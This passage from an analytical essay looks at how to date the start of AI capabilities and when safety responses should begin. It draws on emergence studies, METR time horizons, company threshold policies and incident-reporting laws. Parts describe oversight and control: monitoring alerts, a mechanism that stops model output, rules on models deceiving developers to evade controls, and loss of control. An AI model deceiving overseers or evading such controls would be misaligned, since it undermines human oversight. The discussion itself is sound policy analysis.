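The choice would be easier if skills appeared suddenly, because each model would then clearly have a skill or lack it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) reported many skills that seemed to appear this way. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

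In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same family of models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

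The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent. The whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises by five percentage points a month:

| Month | Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 70% | 3% |
| 6 | 80% | 11% |
| 8 | 90% | 35% |
| 9 | 95% | 60% |

Testers of the same models date the skill to month 0 if they require half the digits to be right, but almost nine months later if they require half the answers to be right.

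Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in measured capability can come from the scoring rule, but a rule that gives no partial credit may still be the right one. If a cyberattack has ten steps and fails when any step fails, a model that completes nine of them has not broken in. A government worried about successful attacks should count only complete attacks. If it also wants early warning, it should track how many steps models complete, since that number starts to rise much sooner.

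In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting conditions. On some tasks, models of the same size either learned the skill well or hardly learned it at all, and making the models larger changed the odds of success. A company that trains one large model may therefore see a sudden jump that it would have seen at a smaller size with a luckier random start.

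A single model's results can also mix clear successes with clear failures. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimated GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over many tasks gives a smooth measure even though each skill may appear abruptly, so "can do two-hour tasks" has a clear start only after somebody chooses the tasks and the success rate.

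Researchers have also tried to date a change in the speed of AI progress. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In a later report, it looked for a change in the growth of four measures of capability and found a change in three of the four.

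Its newest analysis fits one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and another to earlier models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the new line was 4.7 points above the old one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The change can therefore look like a jump, a steeper slope or both, and its date varies by about six months across the analyses.

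### How long a crossing can stay hidden

A capability that grows smoothly still crosses any chosen threshold on some date, though testers may not notice for a while. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how long that delay might be.

In this model, danger is measured on a single scale, y. The newest AI system has a true level y_t, which nobody observes directly. Testers have a set of tests covering the scale, and the test sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which those tests detect a skill at level y. This rate is higher where testers have more good tests. Tests for levels above y_t always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detected the skill.

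To find how far ŷ is likely to fall short, divide the scale between some level y and the true level y_t into thin slices. A slice of width du has a chance r(u)du of producing a detection. The estimate ends up at y or lower only if every slice above y fails to produce one, which has probability

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

Testers have noticed that the system crossed a threshold y* if ŷ is at least y*, which has probability 1 − F(y*). With a constant sensitivity k, this becomes

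chance of having noticed = 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)).

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 in each time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Steps after the crossing | Noticed, k = 2 | Noticed, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
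| 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 5 | over 99% | 92% |

The average lag is 0.5 steps with the better tests and about 1.5 with the weaker ones. If a step is three months, those lags are six or seven weeks and about four and a half months. The weaker tests also miss the crossing altogether 8% of the time.

Next, Bova and colleagues let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if the testers had run out of hard tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to about 40%, but the average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27. The lag looks shorter because the average includes only crossings that the testers eventually noticed, and they now miss many that they would have noticed late. Outbreak figures that leave out events with no known start date may similarly make a country look faster than it is.

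Faster AI progress can also shorten the lag without making anyone safer. If the true level rises by g a month on a long scale, the average lag is 1/(kg) months. Doubling g halves the lag, but when testers notice, the system is still an average of 1/k beyond the threshold.

These lags are illustrative, because nobody has measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues concluded that published evaluations by METR and another testing group, Apollo Research, could not easily be converted into sensitivities. The theory also assumes that a true level exists and that one number can describe it, much as change-point theory assumes a true change point.

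Hard tests are scarce. In METR's current set, only 31 of 228 tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. With that set of tasks, METR could not have reliably determined when a model first reached 30 hours.

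### Old models, new tests

In Bova and colleagues' theory, the estimated danger never falls, because a skill stays on the record once a test has detected it. Real estimates can rise or fall. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, changed the software that runs them, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The release dates below come from Epoch AI.

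| Model | Release | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 14 March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 86 | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 138 | 214 |

Suppose a government had decided to start its clock when a model reached a two-hour time horizon. The first model to do so was GPT-5 on the old estimates but o3 on the new ones, so time zero moves 113 days earlier, although neither model had changed. With a five-minute threshold, the revision moves time zero later, because the first GPT-4 no longer reaches it.

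A small correction could change the o3 date, because the model passed the two-hour mark by only one minute. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modeling mistake had cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 1% cut would put o3 back under two hours. The confidence interval for o3 was already wide, from 74 to 201 minutes, so a careful official would not have treated either date as firm.

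METR attributes most of the January revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. But it also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, which comes closer to testing elicitation alone. The time horizon of o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The intervals are wide, but METR thinks the old software elicited slightly better performance from o3.

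Extra training can reveal more of a model's abilities than a change of software can. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that a little training on a task can make a skill appear in models too weak to show it from prompting alone. With a lot of extra training, though, it becomes hard to say that the skill was already there. Nearly any model could eventually learn a narrow task, and at some point the trainers have added the skill instead of uncovering it.

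A capability has a factual start date only if there is an agreed limit on the effort used to elicit it. Suppose the limit is one engineer, one week and $10,000 of computing. For a given task and success rate, there is an earliest model that could have passed within that limit, even if nobody has tested it. That model's date is a matter of fact, like the date of the first infection in an Ebola outbreak. Without an agreed limit, the start date is a convention, as it is for a slow rise in antibiotic resistance.

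Backdating a capability also requires access to the old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Grok 4, released in July 2025 with an old estimate of 109 minutes, was left out, so we can't tell from these figures whether a new estimate would have put it above two hours. AI companies would have to keep their old models for later testing, as the French doctors kept their COVID-19 samples.

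A first measurement can also be late. METR published a time horizon for o3 on the day of its release, but took 25 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 77 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. METR also skips some models, so one it never measured may have crossed a threshold before the first one in its records.

### What a point is worth in months

According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing by this rate converts uncertainty about a score into uncertainty about a date. If two experts agree on every score but set their thresholds 7 points apart, their start dates will differ by about half a year. For example, the trend line gives a start date of 11 December 2025 for a threshold of 155 and 9 June 2026 for a threshold of 162.

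Measurement error also makes it harder to date the start of a capability. Suppose the threshold is a score of 160. The best estimates put the crossing at 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro with a score of 161.7. But the 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, extends up to 161.2, so that model may already have crossed the threshold. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extends down to 159, so GPT-5.5 Pro may not have crossed it. No model up to mid-August had an interval entirely above 160, so an official who required one would still have been waiting.

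A seven-day time limit would make little sense here. The trend rises by about 0.27 points a week, while the uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the analysis, spans 6.4 points, or nearly 24 weeks of progress. A limit of a year or more might be workable despite that much uncertainty, but AI could improve a great deal before the time ran out.

The index measures general capability, and a particular danger may not rise at the same rate. A company could improve its models' general scores while removing dangerous material from their training data. A series of cyberattack tests is therefore a better source for a start date for skill at cyberattacks, even if it is shorter and noisier than the index.

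### The month automation began

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1% of the company's research and development work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision.

The two figures don't determine a starting month, even for people who accept both. Take the February share as exactly 1%. The months in between could have followed a straight line or grown by the same percentage every month:

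| Share that counts as the start | Straight line | Constant percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | March | May |
| 10% | May | July |
| 20% | July | August |

Automation could therefore have begun in any month from March to August. Monthly figures would show which column is closer to the truth, but they wouldn't determine which row to use. If the February share was really 0.5%, constant growth would bring it to 5% in June instead of May.

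The estimated shares also depend on what "led" means. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, and a different model or a panel of engineers might draw the line between leading and assisting elsewhere. If Anthropic kept the records, re-rating the February work with the August method would show how much of the rise comes from changes in the rating.

Other measures give a much earlier start. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote little of Anthropic's production code before February 2025 and later wrote more than 80% of it. *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. An official who counts writing code as automation would date the start to 2025, while one who requires AI to lead the research would date it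 to 2026.

Outsiders also learn of these changes later than the company does. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A regulator relying on public information could not have acted on it before then, though Anthropic's staff could see the work changing as it happened.

The effect of automation on progress has another start date. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively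 attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress therefore probably sped up before AI became the main reason.

The date also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He argues that adding Anthropic's internal models makes that reading untenable and shows faster growth instead. An outsider could reasonably have dated the change to the release of that one model, while people inside the company saw progress speed up with no obvious start date.

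## What starts the clock on a response to AI

AI companies have to decide when to add safeguards even though nobody can say exactly when a capability began. Since 2023 they have published policies in which they describe dangerous levels of capability and promise precautions once a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and governments have also set a few deadlines.

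### Three company policies

The leading AI companies differ on what starts a duty to act. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

| Policy | What starts the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analyzed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
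| OpenAI, High level | A model reaches the level | Have safeguards ready before release |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A model reaches the level | Have safeguards ready during development |
| Google | A model reaches an alert threshold below the critical level | Assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response |

Google's rule starts the clock earliest. Its alert threshold is much like the lower threshold in African surveillance guidelines, at which staff are told to investigate. Google wants the alert threshold low enough that a model won't pass the critical level before the next assessment. If a capability rises by g points a month and staff assess it every m months, the alert threshold has to be at least g × m points below the critical level. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, so on that scale the gap would have to be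 7 points if staff assessed models every six months. If that rate doubled, the gap would have to be 14 points.

Testing less often widens the gap too. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. If a model can cross a threshold at any time between tests, the longer interval raises the average wait for the next test from six weeks to three months.

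Google can also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This may save pointless work, but a reviewer who sees only the new threshold can't tell that the clock had already started.

OpenAI's written rule requires a response when a model reaches a given capability level, but with its Astra model the company acted on a weaker finding. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company believed Astra did meet the level. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).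 If 1 September is taken as time zero, the response began 25 days before it.

Even the August date is uncertain by a day. The 7 August announcement said the decision was made "last night", which would be 6 August, while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August. One day matters little for a capability that grew over months, but 7-1-7 allows only one day for notification.

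Anthropic's 30-day limit for publishing an analysis starts when the company determines that a model could pose greater risks. That is a low standard of proof, but the determination can come well after the model goes into use. Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally on 1 June, gets worrying test results on 20 June and makes its determination on 20 July. An analysis published on 19 August would be on time, 79 days after the model went into use.

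Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. It would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress at least doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A doubling takes time to recognize. If progress were measured by Epoch AI's index, a doubling would add about 1.2 points a month to the usual rise, so the extra progress would take five or six months to match the 6.4-point uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score. Anthropic can act sooner because its rule also covers a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

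### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic's policy used to group safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons. Its safeguards included software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for it. The company announced that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

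| Starting point | Date | Days until ASL-3 was active |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns that its next model may well need ASL-3 | 24 February 2025 | 87 |
| Anthropic announces that it can't rule out a crossing | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic confirms a crossing | Not by 24 February 2026 | Negative |

The warning came in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the report on that model's testing. The value in the last row is negative because the company activated the safeguards without waiting to confirm a crossing. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) still described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". If it had confirmed a crossing that day, the response would have come 278 days before the confirmation.

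The zero in the middle row is hard to interpret, for the same reason as Thailand's median detection time of zero. Anthropic announced the finding and the safeguards together, but it can't have built the safeguards in a day. It had published plans for them in October 2024, 219 days earlier. The date when staff first concluded that they couldn't rule out a crossing would be more informative than the announcement date.

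A delay of zero can still be a real achievement. Unlike a health ministry facing an outbreak, a company can postpone the hazard by holding a model back until its safeguards are ready. The risk of misuse by Anthropic's customers began with the release, and the safeguards were in place from the first day. But a thief could have taken the weights as soon as they existed, so the clock for theft should start before the release, probably when training finished.

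The requirements for a completed response also changed shortly before the deadline. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. If the safeguards had not been ready in time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that month required the company to "act promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime, but did not specify a number of days.

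Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, and the May 2026 version redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone giving a date for when a model crossed a threshold therefore has to state which version they used, or a change in the wording could look like a change in the model.

### Acting without confirmation

The 2026 forum post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* argues that this kind of uncertainty lets companies cross every warning line without stopping. One such line is "novice uplift", meaning real help to a non-expert trying to make a weapon. According to the post, there are many tests of biological risk, but "no clean, public measurement" shows the date when any model crossed this line, and companies release models before people argue about definitions. The post cites OpenAI, which treated one model as High for biological and chemical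 risk while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The complaint about dates seems right, since neither the ASL-3 announcement nor OpenAI's wording gives a date for the crossing itself. But the companies did add safeguards, and they had reasons for not waiting.

Anthropic's main reason is that its tests no longer show whether the risk is high or low. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is easier than working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. For example, if a study takes nine months and a new model comes out every three months, the results describe a model three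 generations old.

Cost also matters, because inexpensive safeguards are worth adding even when the danger is unlikely to be real. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true at higher levels, where the safeguards could require help from governments. Precaution may therefore become less common as the dangers grow, unless the evidence improves.

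Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It acknowledges that a mere possibility is a disadvantage here, because "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for persuading others, even though it was enough for the company's own decision.

The date when a company can no longer rule something out also depends on its tests. Easy tests bring the date forward, because models soon get perfect scores and the tests stop providing reassurance. Poor elicitation pushes it back. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach this point months apart.

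When tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies may rely on opinion. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to a comment under *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, 11 said no and five said yes or probably, and the company re-interviewed only those five. The commenter calls this asymmetric scrutiny, and the objection is fair because follow-up interviews with one side can only move the result in one direction. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published the report on sabotage risk that crossing the threshold would have required.

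The post discusses earlier writing on red lines by Karl von Wendt, who replied that the lines should be rules about what developers may do, such as limits on how much computing power they may use in training. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to measure a capability.

### Two weeks' notice

The European Union's AI Act already uses computing power, usually called compute, to start a clock. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this criterion, or of learning that the model will meet it:

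latest notice = min(date crossed, date known in advance) + 14 days

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, starting on 1 May. The company knows from 1 March that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so the notice is due by 15 March, 47 days before training begins. If the clock started at the crossing instead, the notice would be due in late May, because training at 10²⁴ operations a day takes ten days to reach 10²⁵.

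The threshold of 10²⁵ operations gives a sharp date for a quantity that grows gradually. A model doesn't change abruptly at that point, any more than malaria does at 50 cases a week. But a company can count operations far more reliably than testers can measure a skill, and the count doesn't depend on how well testers elicit that skill. A regulator can also receive the notice before there is anything to test.

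The weakness of starting the clock at a compute threshold is that it dates when developers used a given amount of compute rather than when the danger arose. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that progress in algorithms had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it is still useful to track.

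Better algorithms let a company reach the same skill with less compute. If they cut the compute needed to a third every year, a skill that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today will take about 2 × 10²⁴ in two years. The first model with the skill would require a notice, but a later one that could do the same damage would not. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, but then the start of the clock again depends on somebody's judgment.

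Compute also determines which incidents count in California. The state's SB 53 applies its incident rules to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counts operations by the law's method, then for most of the Claude models released in 2026, an incident would not start California's clock.

### Deadlines for incidents

An incident is easier to date than a capability because something happens. Several laws and codes therefore set deadlines for reporting one:

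| Rule | Limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of or determines an incident |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model played a part |

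All four clocks start when the developer knows something. They resemble the notification limit in 7-1-7, and none limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. This is understandable in a law, since a company could otherwise miss a deadline before it knew about the incident.

"Knowing" about an incident can still mean different things. In the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the 72-hour reporting limit started when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, her office described the limit as starting when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Suppose an incident happens on 1 July. Staff find strong signs of it on 10 July and establish on 16 July that it meets the legal definition. The limit would probably start on 10 July under the June wording and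 on 16 July under the description from Hochul's office.

| If the clock starts at | 15-day limit | 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The incident, 1 July | 16 July | 4 July |
| Reasonable belief, 10 July | 25 July | 13 July |
| Determination, 16 July | 31 July | 19 July |

Belief and determination are six days apart, twice New York's limit. A company that investigates slowly would gain time under the stricter standard of proof, much as the slower doctor did under the US sepsis measure.

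Many dangerous events don't start these clocks. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm to have occurred. If somebody steals a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft at once but never see how the thief uses them. The main exception is California's rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which doesn't require confirmed harm. As with famine, a clock that starts only after harm leaves out the period when action could have prevented it.

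OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which affected the AI model host Hugging Face, shows why it is useful to record more than one date. OpenAI's account of 18 August describes a pause in some research work "immediately following" the incident, but gives no date for the incident or its discovery. A pause that began within hours of the discovery could have begun days after the incident itself.

The July incident also came before OpenAI's August finding about Astra and did not involve Astra. A clock that started only at the Critical level would have left this incident out. Capability thresholds and incident reports therefore need separate clocks, because reaching a threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to cause an incident.

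### Timeliness targets for AI

Nobody seems to have proposed a full counterpart of 7-1-7 for AI, with separate limits for detection, notification and response. OpenAI's internal targets come closest. When its monitoring system detects worrying activity by a model, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November the company described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

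Together, these targets allow a little over an hour between the first signal and the stop. They suit sudden events well, and the rule about false alarms is sensible because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. But the targets exclude the time before the monitoring system detects anything, so a system that took three days to detect a problem could still meet every target.

Gomez and Machado address a related question in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* They drew up eight criteria, based partly on WHO's rules for disease outbreaks, and applied them to ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. Gomez and Machado argue that a few events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its model, should qualify before anyone confirms harm, because the time to intervene is short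 and no single organization can see both the cause and the damage.

The team considered using detection latency, the time before anyone notices an incident, as a criterion, but left it out because it is a property of the monitoring system, not of the incident. That is a good reason when deciding which incidents are serious, but it means the criteria don't measure the delay that the first limit in 7-1-7 applies to.

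Astra tests how much of 7-1-7 would carry over to a slow gain in capability. OpenAI made its finding public within about a day, so it would meet the one-day notification limit if a public announcement counts as notifying the authorities. The response is harder to score. The company began pausing work at once, but on 18 August, 11 days after the announcement, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The response was probably quick if it was complete once the risky work stopped, but it missed the seven-day limit if every task had to be running safely again. To settle which standard applies, somebody would need to write an AI version of the seven response actions.

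The detection limit doesn't apply here. OpenAI's tests gave signs of the new capability in the few days before 7 August, which dates the first signal, but Astra may have reached the Critical level at any earlier point in its training. Frequent tests during training could narrow that date to the period between two tests, but it would still depend on how testers elicited the capability and how the company applied its definition of Critical.

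There is also little experience to base the numbers on. The designers of 7-1-7 could look at 296 outbreaks to see what was usual. AI companies have announced only a handful of threshold decisions, under definitions that keep changing, and each company decides how much to publish. A limit of seven or 30 days might still help make companies act, but nobody could yet say whether it would be hard to meet.

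Some harms from AI never produce a distinct event that could start the clock. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions", and their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly half a million people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because harm on that scale is constant, a response rule would be triggered every week if any harm were enough, and might never be triggered if it required a single severe incident.

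The proposed solution comes from banking, where firms tolerate a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. AI companies would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set tolerances. The clock would start when the rate of harm rose abnormally. The baseline would have to stay fixed, because a moving baseline can miss a steady rise, as could happen under the malaria rule from Madagascar.
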